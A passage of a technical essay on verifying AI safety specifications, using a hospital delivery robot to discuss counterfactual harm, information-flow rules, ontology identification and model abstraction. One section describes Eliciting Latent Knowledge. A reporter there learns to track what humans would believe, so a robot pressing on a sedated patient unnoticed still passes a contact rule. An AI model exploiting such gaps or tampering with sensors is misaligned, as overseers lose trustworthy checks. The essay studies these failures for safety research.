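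In Petri-net theory, whether this can ever become true is a coverability question. For a net with finitely many states, software can answer it by listing every reachable state. But the corridor's positions are real numbers, and ARIA describes guarantees for such models as an open research problem. For now, the notebook recommends simulation, with methods that make rare events appear more often and then correct for it. According to Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, a team on the programme has built a first model checker for SDCPNs, which uses Monte Carlo optimisation and runs in Petrinaut, the programme's open-source editor. Such sampling estimates the chance of contact but does not prove a bound on it.

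None of the four additions represents Knightian uncertainty. A modeller can partly make up for this by treating the patient's rate of stepping out as an unknown constant θ and proving the bound for every θ in the range. This fits the general form of claim in ARIA's 2024 thesis, which is that, for every θ, if condition A holds at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time lies between two limits. But a constant θ covers only patients whose rate stays the same throughout the trip, a smaller set than the calculation above covers.

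The notebook's worked examples are about gas deliveries, truck maintenance and chip manufacturing. Truck drivers appear only as a number of running hours attached to each truck. The language can represent a person with a skin, but the examples don't include one.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

A plain contact rule counts against the robot even if the patient faints and falls onto it while it is parked. The 2024 thesis avoids this with a counterfactual rule:

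E over ω [ for some person v: Harmed(v) in WorldModel(AIController)(ω) and not Harmed(v) in WorldModel(DoNothing)(ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Each value of ω fixes everything that is unknown, such as when the patient faints and how wet the floor is. The model runs twice with the same ω, once with the AI system in control and once with a controller that does nothing. An injury counts only if it happens in the first run but not in the second, and the rule limits the probability of such injuries to one in ten thousand. A checker can combine the two runs into one model, twice the size, and express this condition as a predicate on the pair. The rule is then an ordinary limit on the probability that the predicate is true.

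The model has to specify how the outcomes of the two runs are related, because the probabilities for each run don't determine this. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. In total, 20% of patients die under either treatment, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

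To explain this preference, Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, here no treatment. The harm to a patient is

max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

averaged over what might have happened under the default, where U is the patient's utility. Treatment 1 harms nobody by this measure. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, those whom it kills and who would have recovered without it.

A clinical trial could not reveal this difference. For either treatment, it would show that half of patients survive without treatment and 20% die with it. Without treatment, those 20% might all have died or all have lived, so the data fit any level of harm from 0 to 20%. The figures of 0 and 10% depend on a causal model of how each treatment works.

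World models for guaranteed-safe AI can have the same gap. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the model gives the possible probabilities of the next state for each action, but not which result of one action goes with which result of another. Two models could therefore give the same probabilities but imply different counterfactual harm. ARIA's formula requires a richer model, in which ω determines what happens under both controllers.

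Logics for such rules already exist. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) adds counterfactual queries to a probabilistic temporal logic and defines their meaning by translating the decision process into a causal model. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) combines temporal and counterfactual operators and outlines a procedure for checking individual trajectories. These logics can express the rule, but the causal assumptions must be supplied separately.

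### What counts as harm

Comparing an action with inaction sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose the delivery robot knocks the patient down a second before the floor-cleaning robot would have. She would have been injured either way, so by ARIA's formula the delivery robot did no harm. Philosophers call this preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a version in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him.

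Their solution is a more careful test of causation, which changes the action while keeping some other facts as they actually were. In the corridor, the cleaning robot did not in fact hit the patient. If that stays fixed and the delivery robot stops in time, she is unhurt, so the delivery robot caused her injury. An action then harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for that person than a default level of utility.
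- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default separates harming people from failing to help them. Beckers and colleagues suggest that an American waiter who gets no tip has suffered a harm, because waiters there can expect one. In much of Europe, where they can't, the same waiter has only missed a benefit. If the patient is entitled to painkillers at eight o'clock, a robot that brings them at ten harms her. ARIA's formula doesn't count the delay as harm, because it compares the robot with one that does nothing, which would never bring the painkillers.

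A system that does nothing always scores zero under ARIA's formula, so the formula does not count it as harm when an AI automates the economy and then stops work. The definition by Beckers and colleagues does count this as harm if the default is continued supplies. It therefore handles the case better, but only because someone has already decided what people are entitled to.

The choice of alternatives also matters. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its driver Bob, to avoid a worse crash. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. If it could also have alerted him, and he could have steered clear, it strictly harmed him. The manufacturer and Bob can each support their position with a correct calculation by using different alternatives.

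These choices greatly change the results. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with 0 and 10% for Richens and colleagues. One reason is that Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment, and many of the patients who die under Treatment 1 would have lived under Treatment 2. A rule that limited harm to 5% would permit Treatment 1 under Richens and colleagues' definition but forbid it under Beckers and colleagues' definition, so a limit such as 10⁻⁴ means little unless the specification says which definition it uses.

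Beckers and colleagues regard the adjustable default as a strength because it shows exactly where people disagree. That is convincing for a court, which hears the dispute afterwards, but a verifier needs the default in advance for every situation the model allows. Checking is also intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect the relevant causal models to have too few variables for this to matter in practice, but a world model of a hospital would have a great many.

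Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, call this definition of harm an appealing starting point but say it would be challenging to apply in a complex world model. To turn it into a rule about boundaries, one could replace "Harmed" with a predicate for a crossing, such as "the robot has read the patient's chart". The rule would then count crossings that would not have happened without the AI system, whether or not they left anyone worse off.

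### Limits on information flow

Suppose the robot must not use the patient's medical chart at all. A single trajectory cannot show whether it has, because a longer route on the day her chart lists an infection may be a coincidence. Checking this boundary requires comparing two trajectories whose conditions differ only in the chart's contents. If the robot behaves differently, it has used the chart.

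Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced this idea, called noninterference, to computer security in 1982. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later developed a general theory of such rules, which they called hyperproperties. An ordinary property classifies each trajectory as good or bad, while a hyperproperty classifies the whole set of trajectories a system could produce, because it depends on how they relate to each other. Noninterference is practical enough that engineers have proved a form of it for seL4, the core of an operating system.

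In a deterministic world, Critch's condition of zero infiltration is a kind of noninterference. If two trajectories agree on the patient's interior, actions and perceptions but differ in the environment, her next interior state and actions must be the same in both. As with counterfactual harm, a checker can run two copies of the model and check whether these differ.

This no longer works when outcomes are random and some leakage is allowed. For example, when L = 1, the interior of the leaky coin always copies the environment. Over a single step, infiltration is zero in a world where the coin always lands heads, as before, and in a second world where it always lands tails, but it is 1 bit in a third world where the coin is fair.

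No limit on the probability of a predicate of single trajectories, or combination of such limits, can reproduce a limit of half a bit on infiltration. The probability of any such predicate in the third world is the average of its probabilities in the first two, so if the first two worlds pass, the third does too. But the first two worlds satisfy the infiltration limit and the third violates it. Limits on the expected value of a numerical feature fail for the same reason.

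This creates a problem for the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which is about features of finite trajectories. Davidad was optimistic about the hypothesis largely because of the work on boundaries, but Critch's measures are not features of that kind. Each trajectory can be given a score so that the average equals the infiltration, but the formula for the score has to include the probabilities of all the other trajectories. The same trajectory therefore gets different scores in different worlds.

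A simpler rule would limit how much the environment can change the probabilities of what happens inside. For any two states of the environment, with the same interior, actions and perceptions, the probability of any next interior state and action may differ by at most δ. For the leaky coin, this difference equals L, the probability that the interior copies the environment. Limiting L to one in a million therefore means setting δ to 0.000001, whereas Critch's measure needed a limit of about 7 × 10⁻¹³ bits. The difference also doesn't depend on how often the coin lands heads. A pump that always delivers the same dose of sedative no longer goes undetected, as long as the model specifies what would happen at other doses.

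HyperPCTL, which Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour introduced in 2018, is a logic for rules of this type. Its formulas can compare probabilities across several copies of a model. For finite Markov chains, in which every uncertainty has a probability, software can always decide whether a formula holds.

Sets of behaviours cause a problem here that they don't cause for contact. Suppose the patient decides to step out with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, and the robot has no influence on her. A verifier that treats the two copies separately must allow for 0.01 in one and 0.03 in the other, so it finds a difference of 0.02 and reports a leak that doesn't exist. Counterfactual rules have the same weakness. If the model leaves open whether the patient stumbles, the verifier must allow for the case where she stumbles only when the robot is active, and so it attributes every fall to the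 robot.

The remedy is to require that she make the same choice in both copies whenever she has perceived the same things. HyperPCTL can partly express this requirement. Its formulas can refer to schedulers (rules for settling the choices that a model leaves open) and can apply one scheduler to both copies. But Ábrahám, Bonakdarpour and colleagues showed in 2020 that no algorithm can decide all such formulas if schedulers may use chance and remember the past. The problem becomes decidable if schedulers depend only on the current state and make no random choices. A patient who avoids the robot because it bumped into her last week is using her memory, so the modeller would have to include her memories in the state, as Critch does with V, which would make the model much larger.

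## Connecting human concepts to the contents of a world model

Every rule for the corridor so far has assumed that someone marked the patient in the model. In a Petri net that is easy, because an engineer adds a token and decides that it stands for her. But a world model might consist of particles, camera pixels, or a few hundred numbers that a neural network learned to use for prediction. None of these has an entry called "patient" or "skin". Ontology identification is the task of finding what in such a model corresponds to a human concept, so that a predicate can refer to it.

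### From a longer corridor to a guarded diamond

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early treatment of the problem, also uses a corridor. An agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells, so its goal refers to a cell in a model it no longer believes.

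His remedy is a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. If U gives the utility of the old states, U ∘ φ gives the utility of the new ones. To find φ, he looks for two maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. Predicting the result of a move directly in one model should give nearly the same answer as translating the state into the other model, predicting the result there and translating back. The two models should also predict the same observations.

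The best of ten runs of a simple search program matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, so the goal carried over. It matched the new second and fourth cells to the old second and third, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between those two old cells.

The split does no harm to a goal at the end of the corridor, but it would matter for a boundary rule. Suppose the patient's bed stands beside the old third cell and the rule bans the robot from that cell. In the new model, the fourth cell is banned, and the middle cell is banned with probability of about one half. A predicate must be true or false, so someone must decide whether to ban the middle cell, and the cautious choice is to ban it too. De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It covers only finite models with the same sensors and actions, and it becomes impractical for large ones.

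John Wentworth described a deeper difficulty in a 2020 forum post, *The Pointers Problem*. People care mostly about things they infer, such as whether a stranger is happy, rather than about raw sense data. In a model these things are latent variables, which nobody observes directly, and some may correspond to nothing in the world, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. An AI system may make wrong predictions if it adopts the human's model, but a better model may have no variable for what the human cares about.

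Wentworth thought that some human concepts would carry over to a world model, because even an alien could discover that examining one tree reveals something about other trees. Skin probably carries over for the same reason. A rule about autonomy has to protect the patient's "own decision", but that concept is less certain to carry over, since a model of her neurons might predict her every movement without containing any variable for a decision.

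The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, then asked whether training could produce the translation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others tamper with the camera, and the pictures look the same. People train a "reporter" to use the system's internal variables to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can label only the cases they understand, and two very different reporters fit those labels perfectly:

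- A direct translator looks up the variables that represent the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe.

A predicate that tracks what happened and one that tracks what people think happened give different answers only when people are mistaken. In a hospital corridor, for example, a "contact" predicate trained on staff labels could come to mean "contact that staff would notice". A robot that pressed on a sedated patient's arm under a blanket would then comply with a rule restricting contact, and the proof of its compliance would be valid.

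Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to favour the translator and found a counterexample to each. One was to penalise complexity, because looking up a few variables should be simpler than simulating a person. This can fail if the system reasons in terms of low-level physics and the question is how many people are in the room. Every layer between people and physical fields, such as molecules and atoms, can make the translation longer, while the human simulator stays the same size. They thought penalising computation time was more promising, because a translator can reuse the system's own work, but they could not show that it would suffice.

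### Three ways to get a patient into the model

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple described his main plan as having people help create the ontology. The model then contains a patient because someone added her, and an auditor can read the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI assistants can help by generating cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For example, two definitions of "patient" might classify everyone in the corridor the same way except a visitor who has fainted, and the staff can then decide whether to include him.

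Christiano and colleagues doubted that human understanding could keep up with machine learning, even with AI assistance. They gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might cost much less than training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. By the same reasoning, a readable model of the corridor may predict less accurately than a learned model that costs the same to build.

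This objection is less of a problem for guaranteed-safe AI than for their own project, because a set of behaviours only has to include what the patient does. Omissions from the model are more serious. Christiano and colleagues describe an attack that corrupts a computer's memory through a physical effect that humans don't understand. A model written by people would leave out this effect, so a proof based on the model would not cover it.

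Dalrymple considered building boundaries into the general framework instead, partly for practical reasons. One can simplify a model of a flowing fluid by dividing the fluid into cells and tracking the net flow across their borders, and he thought a general concept of boundaries might help with models at many scales. But such a framework would also include boundaries around parcels of air, the drip bag and the ward. Having boundaries in the framework would shorten the search for the patient, but someone would still have to identify her and decide which of the bounded things are agents.

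A third route uses uninterpreted neural networks to connect some of the specification's concepts to physical states, while the top of the specification is still written in logic. The contact rule would keep its formula, but "contact" would be a network that takes a state and returns true or false. This approach is level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of specifications, just below level 5, where AI systems write the parts of the specification and humans audit all of them.

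A neural predicate can work on pixels or learned variables without a dictionary, but the proof then concerns the network's output. If the network fails to recognise a patient lying on the floor, a robot can run over her without violating the specification.

Experiments on language models show that it is hard to tie a concept to one place in a network. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that break a network's internal activity into features, aiming to find one feature per concept. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept involved many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts. This could undermine counterfactual rules in particular. For example, if a verifier changes a patient's position in a learned world model to see what would have happened, it may also change a nurse's position.

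Sometimes a specification can avoid the concept. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even if they cannot define correct object detection. Similarly, a rule could forbid the delivery robot to press hard on anything except the floor and the pharmacy hatch. This would protect the patient's body without mentioning her, but it would prevent the robot from helping her up and would not protect her medical chart.

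### When learning recovers the real variables

If developers use a learned model, they need to know whether its variables correspond to anything real. Causal representation learning studies when a learner can recover the hidden causes of its observations. Exact recovery is usually impossible, so researchers settle for a standard that *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) states as follows:

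Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j))

Z* are the true variables and Z the learned ones. The permutation π means that the learned variables may be in a different order, and each ψ_j is an invertible function, so a learned variable may have a different scale from the true one. In the corridor, variable 17 might be the patient's position in unfamiliar units, but we can't tell from the result that it is hers. Confusing two patients does no harm if a rule protects all people equally, but confusing a patient with the floor-cleaning robot would be disastrous.

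A weaker standard requires recovering only blocks of variables. This may suit the concept "person" better, since a model represents a person as a group of variables, such as posture, speed and heartbeat.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions about the data. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) cites a 2023 result for linear models, in which one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify them all and, in the worst case, necessary. A perfect intervention sets a variable's value directly, so its usual causes no longer affect it. But a hospital cannot intervene this way on a patient's heart rate just to learn which variable represents it.

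Later results have weaker requirements. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves, for one class of models, that about log d experimental settings can identify d variables, even if nobody knows which variables each setting changed. A thousand variables would need about ten settings. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) relies partly on sparsity, a preference for models with few dependencies.

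Soft interventions tend to give weaker results than interventions that cut a variable off from its causes. A soft intervention only changes how the variable responds to those causes, as when a nurse asks the patient to walk more slowly. In several of the settings that *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reviews, soft interventions recover each variable only up to a mixture with its direct causes. If the patient slows down when the robot approaches, the learned variable for her speed may include the robot's distance. This is a serious error for a boundary rule because it treats part of the environment as part of the patient.

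Some results apply directly to world models. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that LeJEPA, a method for training networks to represent what they observe, recovers the hidden variables of a broad class of worlds up to a linear transformation. These worlds must have random noise added at each step and statistics that stay the same over time. The patient's position would then be a weighted sum of learned variables, and someone would have to find the weights. Such results are harder to obtain for Petri nets with continuous random motion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) contrast the strong results for discrete time with the less developed theory for continuous time in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*.

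All these theorems refer to "true" variables. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats these variables as a formal device for stating which distinctions the available data and assumptions can recover, not as the world's one correct list. On this view, even a perfect identifiability result yields a family of equivalent descriptions, and people still have to decide which parts of a description make up a person.

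### Concepts that any good model must contain

A different line of theory compares two models with each other and needs no true variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two modellers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

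- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion reveal almost nothing more about a distant one.

Suppose that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy and is therefore natural. Redundancy is sufficient because Bob's variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Λ is part of that information. It is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Λ has to be computable from each one alone.

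The theorem also has an approximate form, which can be applied to the corridor. Suppose the patient is there half the time, and two cameras report whether she is present. Each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other. One camera's report leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about her presence. If Bob's variable accounts for all of the correlation between the two reports, knowing it leaves at most twice that uncertainty, about 0.16 bits. For a yes-or-no question, the best guess has an error probability of at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so the translation is wrong at most about 8% of the time. Lowering this bound to one in a million would require cameras that are wrong only about four times in a hundred million.

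The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the modellers still have to work out which words refer to which variables. With full camera images, a natural latent would have to include everything both images show, including the nurse, the door and the lighting. The patient's presence can still be translated, because the "sufficient" half of the proof requires only that Alice's variable be redundant. But so can "a patient or a laundry trolley is present", and the theorem does not favour either. It also guarantees nothing about things that do not show up in two separate places, such as an intention the patient has not yet acted on.

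So far the theory has had few tests on concepts like "person". *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, criticizes the literature for repeatedly using gases, dogs and biased coins as examples, and proposes a wider list, from a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness. A commenter doubts that "chair" is a natural concept, because chairs have little in common except that one person can sit on them. "Patient" has a similar problem, because a nurse becomes a patient when the hospital admits her, even if her body has not changed. "Living human body" is a better candidate for a natural latent, and the admissions list can then identify which of those bodies belong to patients.

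The theory also had a gap, which took until 2026 to close. An earlier definition, the stochastic natural latent, has a weaker redundancy condition. It requires that X₂ add nothing about Λ once X₁ is known, and vice versa, but Λ may remain partly random. The forum version of *Natural Latents* explains that Wentworth and Lorell switched to the stricter, deterministic definition because they believed they had proved that it covers the same cases. That proof was wrong. The 2025 theorems did not depend on it, but without it the stricter definition might have been less general.

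In 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a new proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. It proves that if X₁ and X₂ each have finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a fixed multiple of the total error of any stochastic one. The multiple was 1,771 in the first version. Contributors have since reduced it to 96 and shown that it cannot be lower than about 1.95. A multiple of 96 is still too large for a safety predicate, because a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic one with a total error of at most 0.96 bits, nearly the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

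Sam Eisenstat, who raised the objection about moving agents, has developed another theory with similar aims. The post *Condensation* introduced it to a wider audience in November 2025.

### When the model changes

Suppose the hospital models the patient as a moving disc, then switches to a model in which she has arms, a gown and a drip line. The old predicate, "the robot is touching the disc", no longer refers to anything. De Blanc's method would look for the closest match between the two models but would not guarantee that it is good.

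Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the old model correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new one explains all the interactions between them, then a natural latent of the old model is a function of the new model's variables. This is a good reason to base predicates on things that show up in several places, such as the position of a body. But a hospital is most likely to revise its model after a wrong prediction. If that prediction concerned the same two parts of the world, the old and new models make different predictions about them and the theorem doesn't apply.

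If B certified the contact bound in the old model and φ translates new states into old ones, B ∘ φ is a natural candidate for a certificate in the new model. A checker still has to confirm that its expected value never rises under the new dynamics, unless someone has already shown that the old model allows for everything the new one can do. Neither theory determines whether the drip line belongs to the patient, a question that didn't arise in the disc model.

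### Do boundaries need less translation?

Boundaries might be easier to translate than other values because their definition uses only cause and information. This is partly right, because reordering variables, or rescaling them without losing information, does not change their mutual information. Critch's infiltration therefore has the same value in a learned model as in the true one, as long as both divide the variables in the same way among the patient's interior, her actions, her perceptions and the environment. The limit δ on how much the environment can change the probabilities inside her has the same advantage, but a limit of 50 newtons does not, because it depends on the units.

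| What the learner recovers | Infiltration | "Force above 50 newtons" |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable, in unknown order and scale | Correct once someone has grouped the variables | Someone must find the force and its scale |
| Blocks of variables | Correct if the blocks fit the four groups | Someone must find the force within its block |
| Each variable mixed with its causes | May be wrong | Someone must first undo the mixing |
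| Linear mixtures of all variables | May be wrong | Someone must first undo the mixing |

This does save work, but the grouping still depends on human concepts. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks when a baby gets its own boundary, and how much alcohol one person can give another before it counts as a violation. Property and town boundaries, as the same commenter notes, vary with law and custom, so measuring information flow will not reveal where they are.

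Labelled examples help only with the clear cases. Staff could label thousands of images of skin without settling whether a prosthetic leg counts as skin. In the discussion of the forum post *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant asks where the information about values would come from if a method could safely extend objective labels to every case. Another answers that it would come from assuming a true dividing line exists and extending the labels cautiously towards it. A cautious method can leave the prosthetic leg undecided, and the verifier can protect undecided objects as if they were skin. But if an empty wheelchair is also undecided, the robot is not allowed to push it out of the way.

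## Choosing the level of detail

Even after someone has located the patient in a world model, her boundary depends on the model's level of detail. In a model of molecules, her skin is a leaky layer that lets water and oxygen through, and "contact" is undefined until someone picks a distance or a force. In a model of bodies, her skin is a surface that the robot either touches or doesn't. In a model of households, her body is a single entry, and the boundaries are front doors and bank accounts. In a model of countries, she is one unit in a population count, and the boundary is a national border.

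An action can cross a boundary at one level of detail but not at another. If the patient's son takes her painkillers from her bedside table at home, he crosses her boundary, but nothing enters or leaves the household. A visiting nurse crosses the household's boundary every morning, perhaps without touching anyone.

Proofs have the same limitation. Suppose a model records positions only by the square metre, and engineers prove in it that the robot and the patient never occupy the same square. In the real corridor, the two can stand in neighbouring squares and still press against each other. To apply a proof from a coarse model to a finer one, someone has to show how the two models are related. Sound abstraction and causal abstraction are two ways to do this, and they transfer different kinds of rule between models.

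### Sound abstraction

A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows for everything the detailed model can do. Dalrymple and colleagues give the formal condition. The detailed model has a set of states X and dynamics f, which supply the probabilities of the next state. The coarse model has states A and dynamics g. A relation a links each detailed state to the coarse states that can stand for it. The abstraction is sound if

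f ∘ a ≼ a ∘ g

where each side runs from left to right. On the left, the detailed model takes a step and the relation translates the result. On the right, the translation comes first and the coarse model takes the step. The symbol ≼ means that the right side allows everything on the left.

A safety proof carries over from the coarse model to the detailed one because any detailed trajectory that ends in contact would have a matching coarse trajectory. Proving that the coarse model has no such trajectory therefore rules out contact in both. An upper limit on the probability of contact carries over in the same way. The coarse predicate must also be true of any coarse state that covers even one detailed state with contact.

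### The corridor in cells

Suppose the corridor is 10 metres long and the robot must never come within 5 cm of the patient. For simplicity, treat both as points on a line. With cells 10 cm long, the robot and the patient each have 100 possible positions, so there are 10,000 pairs to check.

With 10 cm cells, two points in neighbouring cells can be almost touching or almost 20 cm apart. A sound check has to flag every pair of neighbouring cells to catch the first case, so it raises false alarms in the second. Measuring between cell centres, which are 10 cm apart, would avoid these false alarms but would also pass a robot one millimetre from the patient.

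With 2 cm cells, the check flags pairs of cells up to three apart, so any two points in a flagged pair are at most 8 cm apart. But the check has to cover 250,000 pairs.

| | 10 cm cells | 2 cm cells |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of positions to check | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Largest gap that the check may flag | almost 20 cm | 8 cm |
| Share of pairs flagged (the exact rule forbids 1.0%) | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Where the patient may be after walking 1 m | 0 to 2 m along | 0.8 to 1.2 m along |

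The last row comes from the dynamics, where coarse cells cause more imprecision. Suppose the patient walks at a steady 5 cm per step. With 10 cm cells, she either stays in her cell or enters the next one, depending on where in the cell she started. The coarse model doesn't record her position within the cell, so it must allow both at every step. After 20 steps she has walked one metre, but the model allows anything from standing still to two metres. With 2 cm cells, she advances two or three cells per step, and the range after 20 steps is only 40 cm wide. A robot that must keep clear of everywhere she might be therefore has far more room to move in the finer model.

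A real corridor also has width. If it is 2 metres wide, the number of pairs rises to 4 million with the larger cells and 2.5 billion with the smaller ones. Adding the nurse and the cleaning robot gives about 16 trillion combinations with the larger cells and 6 quintillion with the smaller ones.

For some boundary rules, proofs don't carry over from the coarse model to the detailed one at all. Suppose the robot must always leave the patient a way past it, and she needs 58 cm, but the gap between robot and wall is 55 cm. With 10 cm cells, the coarse model has to allow for any gap from 50 to 60 cm, so it includes trajectories in which she gets past. Engineers could therefore prove in the coarse model that she can get past, even though she can't in the actual corridor. To prove that something remains possible, they need a coarse model that includes only what the detailed model can definitely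 do.

ARIA's rule against harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing mixes the two directions. A sound check must count an injury in the robot's run if it is possible, and an injury in the do-nothing run only if it is certain. The rule carries over in this form, but with a coarse model the check will attribute to the robot many falls that it didn't cause.

### When interventions have to match

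Causal abstraction relates what happens in the two models when someone intervenes. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, reduce the many versions in the literature to one equation:

Q_H ∘ τ = τ ∘ Q_L

Here τ translates detailed values into coarse ones, Q_L is an intervention in the detailed model, and Q_H is its coarse counterpart. (This time the right-hand operation in each pair is applied first.) Intervening in the detailed model and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening in the coarse model.

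An equality is much harder to satisfy than ≼. A coarse model might have a variable for which cell the patient is in, and an intervention that moves her one cell to the left. In a detailed model, she might step there herself, or the robot might shove her there and knock her over, so the intervention has no single effect. A sound abstraction can allow for both a standing and a fallen patient after every move, but a causal abstraction has to add a variable, such as her balance, or exclude the shove.

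Excluding interventions is a recognised remedy. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example of a coarse model that fails the definition of strong abstraction, which requires every coarse intervention to have a detailed counterpart. Excluding one kind of detailed intervention makes the model a useful abstraction. This is reasonable for a scientist who will never perform the excluded intervention. For guaranteed-safe AI, the excluded interventions must also be ones that the AI system cannot perform. The shove cannot be excluded on these grounds, because it is the action the rule was supposed to cover.

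Whether a coarse model counts as a valid abstraction also depends on the definition used. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example of a coarse model that has lost a real causal link but still meets the weakest common definition, exact transformation. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also describes that definition as arguably too flexible, and uses a stricter one from Beckers and Halpern. Under the weaker definition, a model in which the robot's speed has no effect on injuries might pass. Lorenz and Tull report that researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation.

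Where causal abstraction holds, both upper and lower limits on the effects of matched interventions carry over between the detailed and coarse models. It can therefore support the rule about leaving the patient a way past, which sound abstraction cannot. Causal abstraction alone is not enough for comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) points out that the probabilities in these comparisons depend on how likely each detailed state is, given the coarse one, and on which detailed intervention represents a coarse one. The paper cites Judea Pearl's conclusion that, even within a single model, precise answers to the second question rest on ad hoc assumptions.

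*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) offers a partial solution, an algorithm for building a coarse model that agrees with the detailed one on every counterfactual question that can be stated in the coarse variables. The algorithm reconstructs the lost detail and feeds it to the detailed model's mechanisms. But it starts from the detailed model, so engineers can use it to simplify a model they already trust, but not to verify one they wrote at the coarse level.

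### Why information rules may not survive

Suppose the robot can reach the ward by a left-hand or a right-hand route, and the rule is that its route must not reveal what is in the patient's chart. In the coarse model, the robot can take either route whatever the chart contains, so an observer who sees it turn left learns nothing about the chart.

In the detailed model, the robot turns left if the chart lists an infection and right if it doesn't. The coarse model allows every one of these trajectories, so it is a sound abstraction and any proof about contact carries over. But anyone who watches the robot can tell whether the chart lists an infection. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) uses the name for the fact that information-flow security is not generally preserved when a specification becomes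 more detailed. The paradox arises because information-flow rules are hyperproperties, which depend on how trajectories compare.

*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a program that uses a stack, a store that returns the most recent item first. If programmers replace an ideal stack, whose operations are instantaneous, with a real one whose operations take several steps, the program keeps all its safety properties. But whoever controls the order in which the threads run can now cause a secret to leak through a public variable.

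A stricter rule avoids the paradox by requiring any two trajectories that differ only in the chart to follow the same route, however the model settles its open choices. Removing trajectories can't break this rule, so it carries over to the detailed model. But the coarse corridor model violates it, because one trajectory goes left and another goes right. The engineers have to settle the route in the coarse model, or at least specify that the choice doesn't depend on the chart, and then prove that the detailed model conforms.

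Even the stricter rule covers only what the coarse model contains. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, show this with a message queue adapted from ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs apart. In the abstract version, a program sends a message and gets no reply. In one implementation, the sender also learns whether the recipient's queue is full. The recipient can fill or empty its queue, and so send signals to a program that it is not allowed to contact. The usual proof of correctness compares only the messages in the two queues, so it accepts this implementation. (Leaks through hardware that a verified model left out are a similar problem.)

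Sun and colleagues fix this with a stronger link between the models. Each detailed step must either be invisible to the observers or match an abstract step that the security policy treats in the same way. With this link, the detailed system is secure if the abstract one is. They checked the proofs by machine and found that the extra requirement did not add much work in their case studies. A boundary rule about the patient's chart could use such a link, but only if somebody lists everything an observer in the corridor can notice, including the robot's speed and motor noise.

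A coarser model can either raise or lower Critch's infiltration measure. If the model omits detail from the patient's senses, ordinary perception can count as infiltration, as it did with the slow clock. If an influence bypasses her senses but the model omits the part of her mind that the influence changes, measured infiltration can fall to zero. A low reading in a coarse model is therefore no evidence that the reading would be low in a finer one.

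### How small a model can be

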